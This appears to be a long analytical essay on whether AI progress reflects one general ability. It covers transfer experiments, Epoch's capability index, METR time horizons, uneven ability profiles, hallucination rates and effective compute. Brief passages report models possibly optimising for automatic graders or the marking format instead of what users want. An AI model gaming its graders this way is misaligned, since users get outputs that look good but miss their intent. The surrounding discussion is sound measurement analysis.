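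In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can rise together without a general ability. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a large number of them. Two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same elements. If each test uses 80 of 100 elements, chosen at random, any two tests will share about 64, and their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8.

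A later theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help each other grow, so abilities that start out separate become correlated. For instance, a child with a larger vocabulary gets more out of books, and reading in turn builds vocabulary.

Both theories have counterparts in language models. A maths problem, a legal question and a request for code all require the model to read instructions and keep track of details, so the tests overlap in the skills they require. Practice at coding might also make a model better at logic, and vice versa. The correlations are harder to interpret in models than in people, because developers design each generation of models to beat the last on known tests and train different models on much of the same internet text.

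### Training on one skill and testing another

A better way to find the cause is to train one model further on a single domain, then test it on domains left out of the training. Scores should rise in every domain if one ability governs them all (Epoch AI's "deep" world), but only in the trained domain if abilities are separate (its "contingent" world). If Thomson's theory or mutualism is closer to the truth, the gains should spread to related tasks and shrink as tasks become less similar to the trained domain.

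Several recent experiments have used reinforcement learning in this way. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on one category of computer-generated puzzles and tested them on others. Training on games improved algebra scores by 21.8% and scores in a category called cognition by 13.1%. These gains look like good evidence for a shared ability, although the models made little progress on the games themselves. The paper suggests that the models became better at satisfying several constraints at once, but they may have learned something more superficial, such as giving answers in the format the marking program accepts.

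*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects improved models' performance in maths, coding and science, while performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when models trained on those tasks directly. Even in maths and coding, training on other subjects raised scores much more on the easier tests than on the hard ones.

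The paper's explanation is that maths, code and science are common in pretraining text. If so, reinforcement learning in another subject may only bring out skills that a model already has. For example, a model that does better at algebra after training on games may already have been able to do the algebra. This would explain why the benefit is largest on easy problems, and it would make the results weaker evidence for one ability than they first appear.

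In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), models trained only on maths kept or slightly improved their scores on general reasoning and coding, which the paper presents as transfer. The result shows that specialised training needn't damage other abilities, but if maths training had raised a single underlying ability, the other scores should have risen more.

Training can also push abilities in different directions. Hardy and colleagues compared models with different kinds of post-training, controlling for size. Models with one common kind of instruction tuning were much better at following precise instructions than their general level would suggest, and worse at a test of reasoning about stories. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor, but size had almost no separate effect on several of the benchmarks. These comparisons are less reliable than an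 experiment because different people built the models. Still, they fit the idea that large-scale pretraining raises many abilities together while post-training shapes them separately.

Another check is to use tests that developers have had little reason to prepare for. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. In one, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens without checking the same box needlessly. In another, it has to work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when the rule changes. In the third, Raven's matrices, it has to identify the missing piece of a visual pattern. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. We would expect this if one underlying ability raised scores on many tests, since few developers are likely to have worked on finding tokens in boxes.

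Some of the results count against a single general ability. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of general intelligence in people, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. They correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, though only six models had taken both. With so few models, none of these figures is precise. Difficulty with images may also partly explain the low correlation, since the models did worse with images on all three tests, but that would still be a weakness that the general score doesn't reveal. Epoch AI has begun making similar comparisons with the board game Earthborne Rangers, plotting each model's result against the score that Epoch's capability index predicts.

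The experiments so far don't fit either world neatly. Training in one domain often helps in others, which would be surprising if all abilities were separate, but the help is uneven and is weakest on hard problems and unfamiliar kinds of task. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if progress in one area carried over fully to the rest. Epoch AI thinks this spending may be stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is, but notes that such training could turn out to transfer well. Even in a contingent world, it expects models to keep improving at most things at once, for as long as developers can afford each improvement.

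## What do the numbers on a capability index measure?

Studies of a general factor need models that have all been tested on the same benchmarks, but few have been. Developers stop using a benchmark once their models score close to 100% on it, and older models would get almost nothing right on the benchmarks that replace it. GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models from different years on one scale despite these gaps.

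### Building the scale

Ho and colleagues, who devised the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. A benchmark whose tasks range from easy to very hard has a shallow slope, so scores on it rise slowly as capability increases.

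We can reverse the formula to calculate a model's capability from its score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% has odds of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. The natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, so the model's capability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 27% is 1 unit below that difficulty, so the two models are 3 units apart.

Models that have taken two benchmarks link them. In this imaginary example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and only model Q has taken both.

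| Model | Old benchmark (difficulty 0) | New benchmark (difficulty 3) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | not tested | 73% | 4 |

If we set the old benchmark's difficulty at 0, the scores on it put P at 0 and Q at 2. Q scores 27% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 1 unit above Q, at 3. R scores 73% on the new benchmark, which puts R 1 unit above its difficulty, at 4. R is therefore 4 units above P, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

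The comparison depends on the link being accurate. If Q's developer had trained Q specifically for the old benchmark, and Q's real level was 1, the new benchmark would belong at 2 and R at 3.

Real data contain many such links. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and they used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The method used no release dates or training compute figures, so the steady rise they found over time was not built into it.

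This is a form of item response theory, which examiners use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. An exam may have hundreds of questions and thousands of candidates, but Lewis notes that the ECI has about fifty benchmarks and two hundred models, and that the typical model has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. The ECI also treats each benchmark as a single question, because results on individual questions often aren't available. This makes the weights somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight without changing any of the questions or answers.

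The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double every capability and difficulty and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Like chess ratings, the index has no maximum.

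### The record and the trend

These are some of the models that have held the record, with the scores that Epoch AI used for an analysis in September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
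| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The record has since reached 174, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data. The two leading models are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the record has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The September analysis predicted about 169 for early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175, so a record of 174 is near the top of that range.

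A little of the excess may come from recalculation. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results can change a model's score even if the model itself hasn't changed. Claude Opus 4.5 had a score of 150 in the September data, but Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page now lists 152.

### One axis or four

In the ECI formula, the predicted score on every benchmark rises with C_m, the model's capability, so the more capable of any two models should do better on every benchmark. Real models don't fit this pattern, as Ho and colleagues accept, but the single number still predicts scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. However, the same results had helped to set the capability numbers, so this was an easier test than predicting new results.

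Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for maths and software engineering, and a model that leads the general index can trail on one of these. GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

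A single axis works much less well for comparing models with people. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. Giving the person and the model one capability number each can't reproduce both results, because whichever has the higher number should score higher on both tests.

A four-axis version of the index, from the summer of 2026, replaces C_m with four separate skills. Each benchmark gives its own weights to the skills, and a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The researchers also added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. They named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

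- fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic capabilities, from long practical tasks
- "legacy QA", from older question-answering tests

The best models scored above every group of people on the science axis, about level with skilled generalists on the agentic axis, and still below human experts on fluid intelligence. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did.

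The data alone don't determine these four skills, though. The method has to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of only about six scores. Repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill and that new versions of a model tend to improve on the last. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the groups of people differently. The results are good evidence that people and models don't fit on one axis, but much weaker evidence that there are four skills or that these are the right ones.

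### A straight line and an exponential

While the ECI has risen in a roughly straight line, time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown exponentially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. It then estimates each model's time horizon with a formula much like the ECI's:

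P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If the slope is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, each doubling of t adds 1 to its logarithm. A model with a time horizon of one hour then completes 73% of half-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks.

The logarithm of h has the same role in this formula as C_m has in the ECI's. If log h rises in a straight line over time, h doubles at regular intervals, so the same progress can look steady on a chart of log h and accelerating on a chart of h.

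When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, GPT-5, which scored 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have a time horizon 16 times as long. Ho and colleagues found that their capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in log time horizon. By their conversion, a year's gain at the frontier corresponded to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long.

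Lewis doubts that either chart shows the true rate of progress. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the ECI rose from 150 to 155 and the time horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the gain would be 40% as large as all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe.

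He attributes the exponential growth to how long tasks take people. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need grows exponentially, and a less able person takes some multiple of a more able person's time. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers at tasks from METR's codebase, but we wouldn't normally call them ten times as capable. If a model steadily became able to do harder tasks, its time horizon would therefore grow exponentially.

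A commenter on Lewis's post replied that the ECI and time horizon express the same thing in different units, so they don't conflict. Lewis would accept most of this, since he calls the two charts essentially the same picture. In the earlier example, the model that scored 88% was 3 units above the one that scored 27% and had 20 times its odds of success. Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows how much more capable the first model is.

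### Where the equal steps come from

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that these equal steps come from the choice of the logistic curve. On that curve, going from 88% to 95% on a benchmark counts for about as much as going from 27% to 50%. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first gain would count for less than a third as much as the second. The data give little reason to prefer either, since the two fitted almost equally well in a test Lewis cites, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the straight line.

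Lewis considers this a fairly small problem on its own, because reasonable curves give similar overall results. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness.

If we drop that assumption and let each benchmark have any rising curve, we could replace every capability C with C³, redraw the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. Models at 1, 2 and 3 would move to 1, 8 and 27. Their order would stay the same, but the two gaps between them would no longer be equal, and the second would be almost three times as large as the first. Benchmark results couldn't show which version was right, so this looser approach, which psychometricians call Mokken scaling, can only put models in order.

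We could instead use only benchmarks with equal slopes. A one-unit gain would then multiply the odds of success by the same amount on every benchmark, as a 100-point lead in chess ratings gives the same chance of winning at every level. This would be an interval scale for answering benchmark questions. Lewis's remaining objection is that equal steps in answering maths questions may not be equal steps in mathematical ability. The problem mostly disappears in chess, because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning at it.

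People's impressions of the models don't settle what the index measures. On the original scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found the earlier step more impressive. The Ho paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that scarce data made the older scores unreliable. Lewis thinks there was no reason to expect the index to match how impressed people felt.

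Some commenters sympathized with Lewis, and one wrote that almost everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another sympathetic commenter pointed out that even temperature involves a choice, since we could count the rise from 10 to 100 kelvin as equal to the rise from 100 to 1,000. This commenter thought that engineers get by by finding measurements that predict the outcomes they need and constantly checking that the predictions still work.

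That is a good defence of using an index to predict something specific, but it doesn't make the steps on the index equal. Lewis grants that some scales are better than others. Capability is surely closer to the ECI than to the ECI raised to the 250th power, but he thinks a scale has to do much better than that before we can trust its intervals.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) argues that they have. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted results in the following months. They then added another data point and repeated the test.

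On the first three measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A company that splits one improvement into many small releases could appear to be moving faster, so the researchers also filled in values between releases, and the result held. WeirdML showed no acceleration.

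This is stronger evidence than Ho and colleagues had. They found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, but their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

Lewis suggests that the tests may have changed along with the models. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks reasoning models do best. An index that includes more of these tests would favour the new models. The slopes of the newer benchmarks are also about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of the older ones.

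METR's tasks may have a similar problem, because they come from different sets. The shortest are single software actions, while most of the longer ones need many actions in a row. If a task takes ten actions, raising the success rate on each from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from 35% to 60%. Longer tasks would separate models more sharply, and steady progress would seem to speed up once models had mastered the short ones, which is about where Lewis finds a bend.

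He also mentions a strange result that fits this account. If we count all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, its estimated time horizon falls by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. The ECI formula allows for different slopes, so steeper benchmarks don't necessarily distort the scores. The older benchmarks may seem to have shallower slopes only because most of the results come from recent models, which score close to the maximum on them.

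Unequal steps alone couldn't explain a sudden acceleration, because stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve but can't create or remove a sharp bend. To produce one, the scale would have to change abruptly at about the level that models reached in 2024, which is roughly what Lewis proposes.

We could test this by checking whether progress among models without reasoning also sped up at that level. But the record-setters among them stop at 137.6 (GPT-4.5), and the reasoning models start at 136.6 (o1-mini), so the two groups hardly overlap. The bend may also not be sharp, since Epoch AI found that several smoothly accelerating curves predicted well too.

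WeirdML doesn't show which of the two accounts is right either. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for the benchmark's unusual restrictions, while Lewis points out that a single benchmark doesn't join older tests to newer ones. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Models most likely did start improving faster at maths and programming, but by an uncertain amount. Epoch AI warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much, because developers can check answers in maths and programming automatically, which makes those subjects easier to train on.

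### Rankings, gaps and ratios

The ECI ranks models reliably when their scores are far apart. The interval for GPT-4 ends at 130 and the one for GPT-5.2 Pro starts at 153, so there is little doubt that GPT-5.2 Pro does better on benchmarks in general. The ranking is much less reliable near the top. Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro with 162.5 against 161.7, but both scores have intervals about six points wide.

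Rough comparisons between gaps are reasonable too. GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4, while GPT-5 Pro is only 0.3 points above GPT-5. The second gap in capability could be larger only if the curve relating scores to capability were very strange. But we can't conclude from the scores that the first gap in capability is 80 times the second.

Ratios between the scores themselves mean nothing. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the ECI and 46% higher on the original scale, although both scales come from the same method. So a model that scores 174 on the ECI isn't 16% more capable than GPT-5. The ECI and time horizon also can't show whether progress is linear or exponential, because nobody has shown that equal steps on either measure represent equal gains in capability.

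An employer can't tell from a high score whether a model is good enough for a job. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

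## How uneven are the abilities of a single model?

A model can be better than experts at one task and worse than a child at another. People call this unevenness jaggedness. The term spread after Dell'Acqua and colleagues published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment in which some of 758 management consultants had access to GPT-4. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. On a task just outside those abilities, they were more likely to get the wrong answer than consultants without it. Tasks within and outside GPT-4's abilities could look equally hard, so the consultants had no easy way to tell when to trust the model.

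Sceptics treat jaggedness as evidence against general capability because, they argue, one number can't describe a system that is very good at some things and very bad at others. Whether this argument works depends on the baseline used to judge the abilities uneven.

### Uneven compared with what?

These imaginary scores, each out of 100, show three different comparisons.

| | Maths | Writing | Remembering last week | Average |
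|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 40 | 60 | 95 | 65 |
| Older model | 60 | 50 | 4 | 38 |
| New model X | 85 | 70 | 10 | 55 |
| New model Y | 65 | 90 | 10 | 55 |

All three models are uneven compared with people, because they are better at maths and far worse at remembering. This makes it hard to put people and models on one scale, but it has little effect on how the models rank against each other. X and Y both score higher than the older model on every test, so they rank above it however the tests are weighted.

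Each model's abilities are also uneven across domains. The gap between the best and worst scores is 56 points for the older model and 75 for X, so X is more uneven, even though it scores higher in every domain.

X and Y have the same average score but different strengths, so which one ranks higher depends on how much weight each ability gets. Only such differences in strengths between models directly rule out a single ranking.

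Comparing a model's abilities across domains is harder than the table suggests, because scores of 85 in maths and 70 in writing may not be in the same units. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* rates how much of each ability a test question demands, from 0 to 5. The researchers wrote the levels with people in mind, so that most adults could meet a level 1 demand and only a small minority could meet level 5. They caution that a 4 for one ability isn't equivalent to a 4 for another. A claim that a model is better at language than at planning often means that it compares more favourably with people in language than in planning.

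With that caveat, the study's six models, from Google and OpenAI, had similar and very uneven profiles. On a logarithmic scale, their estimated ability averaged 5.59 for factual knowledge and 0.29 for object permanence, which involves keeping track of objects that are out of sight. The models' overall levels varied much less, from about 2.6 to 3.7.

### A score out of ten for ten abilities

The best-known profile of this kind comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each of which counts for 10% of the total. It takes these abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of test scores.

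| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests of long-term storage measure whether a model can recall things like the name of someone it met yesterday or the plot of a film it watched last weekend, and neither model scored any points. On retrieval, both earned their 4 points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the 4 points available for avoiding made-up facts. GPT-5 could recognise and generate some images but scored 0 on visual reasoning.

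Both profiles are very uneven, but GPT-5 still ranks clearly above GPT-4. It scores higher on seven abilities and the same on three, so changing the weights affects only the size of its lead. If storing memories counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the scores would fall to 15 for GPT-4 and 32 for GPT-5.

The comparison was easy because one developer released the two models more than two years apart. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two, so we don't yet know from this framework whether today's closest rivals can be clearly ranked, or whether the newest models still score zero on storing memories.

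Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead. A system could score 90% overall but 0 on storing memories, a kind of amnesia that would limit almost everything it did. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same scores but gives weak areas more weight than a plain average does. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is an extreme example. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie. No sensible averaging rule could put GPT-4 ahead, though, because raising one ability while holding the others fixed should never lower the total.

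The zeros also help explain why studies find a strong general factor in such uneven models. The ADeLe Team, which measures models on 18 abilities, points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack. If every model scores 0 on storing memories, that test can't correlate with anything. This also weakens the team's own objection that so few factors can't fit such uneven models, because factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, and much of the unevenness is a difference between models and people. A new factor might still appear if one developer solved long-term memory before the others, since models would then differ in it.

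### Time horizons outside software

METR's time horizon can also be used to compare domains, because it measures a model's ability in each one by how long people need for the tasks the model can complete. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. For science questions, maths contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates.

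A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings. If each doubling takes four months, computer use is about two years behind, which is how METR describes it. If both kinds of task keep the same pace, the time horizon for computer use will stay 50 times shorter and reach each level about two years later.

Growth rates differed more in other domains. On a maths contest benchmark, the horizon doubled about every three months, or 16-fold in a year. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months, a gain of only about 50% a year. However, Tesla's is a separate system from a separate developer, so the comparison is evidence about AI as a field and not about the abilities of one model.

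A time horizon makes no sense for some tasks. On a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for those between 30 minutes and an hour. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, mainly because a longer video doesn't make a question much harder.

METR calls each result fairly noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, and for benchmarks with only an overall score, METR had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The benchmarks also favour tasks that AI is good at. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid jobs in the United States, depend on skills that these tests mostly leave out. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of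 magnitude.

Most of this unevenness is relative to people. A short horizon for computer use means that models struggle with tasks people finish quickly, but the horizon could be equally short for every model. To find out whether a single ranking of models fails, we need to compare models with similar overall scores.

### What models do when they don't know

The clearest recent example is how often models guess. Artificial Analysis asks each model 3,000 factual questions and scores accuracy and guessing separately, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share for which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

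Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, gives the rates for three rivals. The table lists these rates beside each model's score on the company's overall index.

| Model | Overall index | Guesses when it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
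| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, a model that guesses as often as GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 wrong answers, while one that guesses as often as Gemini 4 Argon would give one or two.

Ranking these models by how often they guess gives a very different order from the index, but this is hard to see in the index because guessing has little weight in it. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the current version, in which accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the total and avoiding guesses for 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by about 4.6 points on everything except guessing, and trails it by 48 points on guessing. The two models would tie if avoiding guesses counted for about 9% and the other weights shrank in proportion. Gemini 4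 Argon would need a weight of about 22% to catch up. Someone using a model to look up drug doses might reasonably choose an even higher weight.

Guessing may be partly a habit rather than a capability, since a model that guesses might be able to hold back if its developer trained it to. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that in November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro gave more correct answers than any other model but still had a hallucination rate of 88%. It also found that accuracy rises closely with a model's size. Knowing more facts and admitting ignorance seem to be fairly separate. But recognising the limits of one's knowledge is also a skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues count it as part of memory.

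Even leaving guessing aside, neither of the leading models is best at everything. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads it on scientific research tasks, on building interactive 3D scenes (1,318 to 1,271) and on a preview test of robotics (79 to 75). Lee reported a similar split between their predecessors, with one ahead in maths and the other in software engineering. These differences are modest compared with the gap between either model and one from 2023, and they matter most when choosing between models near the top.

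### Why some abilities lag

Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answers, as in maths and programming, and much slower for something like a business plan. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, and it expects models to find real work harder. This could make a model's abilities look more even than they are, since benchmarks tend to omit the tasks that are hardest to train on.

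Automatic marking can also train a model toward the wrong goal. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one commentator's judgement, although he reports that most of the feedback on the model has been negative.

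Uneven training data probably matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the high scores for knowledge, reading, writing and maths to the vast amount of material available for learning them. This fits the workplace profiles, in which knowledge and language rank near the top. However, the effect of training data is hard to separate from that of checkable answers, because maths has plenty of both.

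Sometimes a model does badly at a task because it lacks a necessary component. GPT-4 scored 0 on hearing because it couldn't process sound, and GPT-5 scored 6 because it could. A model that keeps nothing between conversations will fail any test of remembering last week's events, however well it reasons. Developers often work around such gaps by giving a model a very long input to make up for poor long-term memory, or a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. The workarounds do count if capability means what a properly equipped system can do, but they may stop working on tasks that take weeks.

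The best evidence that a missing part can hold a model back comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of one model in two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, the system also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories. This raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort, and from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort.

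The model was the same in both set-ups, so better data or more training can't explain the difference. Its apparent weakness in reasoning was largely a failure to keep track of its earlier reasoning. This result only concerns memory within a single game, though, and doesn't show that the model could remember a user's preferences a month later.

### Are the weak areas catching up?

Some weak abilities have caught up very quickly. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 around games that people can solve and AI systems struggled with. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 99.9%. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on that measure. ARC Prize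 doesn't consider this proof of AGI because the games, unlike most real-life situations, have fixed rules and clear goals.

Computer use has also improved. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reported that people completed about 73% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, while the best systems completed a little over 40%. The benchmark's creators had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which is a narrow problem for developers to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a new record in computer and browser use, which shows progress over earlier systems but doesn't by itself show how the model compares with people.

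The workplace profiles are more mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning and mental simulation, far above the next model's 2.37, while scores for knowledge and language differed relatively little across the six models. The newer models therefore improved most in an area where models had been weak. But object permanence and instrumental reasoning remained among their weakest abilities. Estimates for these weak areas are also the hardest to separate from estimates for other abilities, because the same test questions tend to require several abilities at once.

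Guessing has declined, but not steadily. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this didn't reduce accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored five points higher on the overall index, but its guessing rate rose to 59%. Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the questions in between, so part of that rise may come from the new questions.

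## Does effective compute put AI progress on one axis?

Effective compute is an attempt to express AI progress as a single quantity, measured in FLOP. It is based on what goes into training, whereas capability indexes and profiles are based on test results. Training compute alone isn't enough, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU.

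Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods relative to a fixed reference method. "Methods" covers everything except the amount of arithmetic, including the network design, the training procedure and the choice of data. If a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as the reference, the model's effective compute is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Somebody using the reference method would need that much physical compute to match the model.

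The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which training compute would have had to increase to bring the same improvement without it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates this gain for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It fits an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on GPQA Diamond, and uses it to estimate that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1.

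This calculation uses o1's score to estimate the multiplier, without information about how OpenAI trained the model. On a single test, effective compute is therefore a test score converted into FLOP, and the conversion works for any test on which scores rise with compute. Showing that progress has one axis would require different tests to give the same multiplier.

### From image recognition to forecasts

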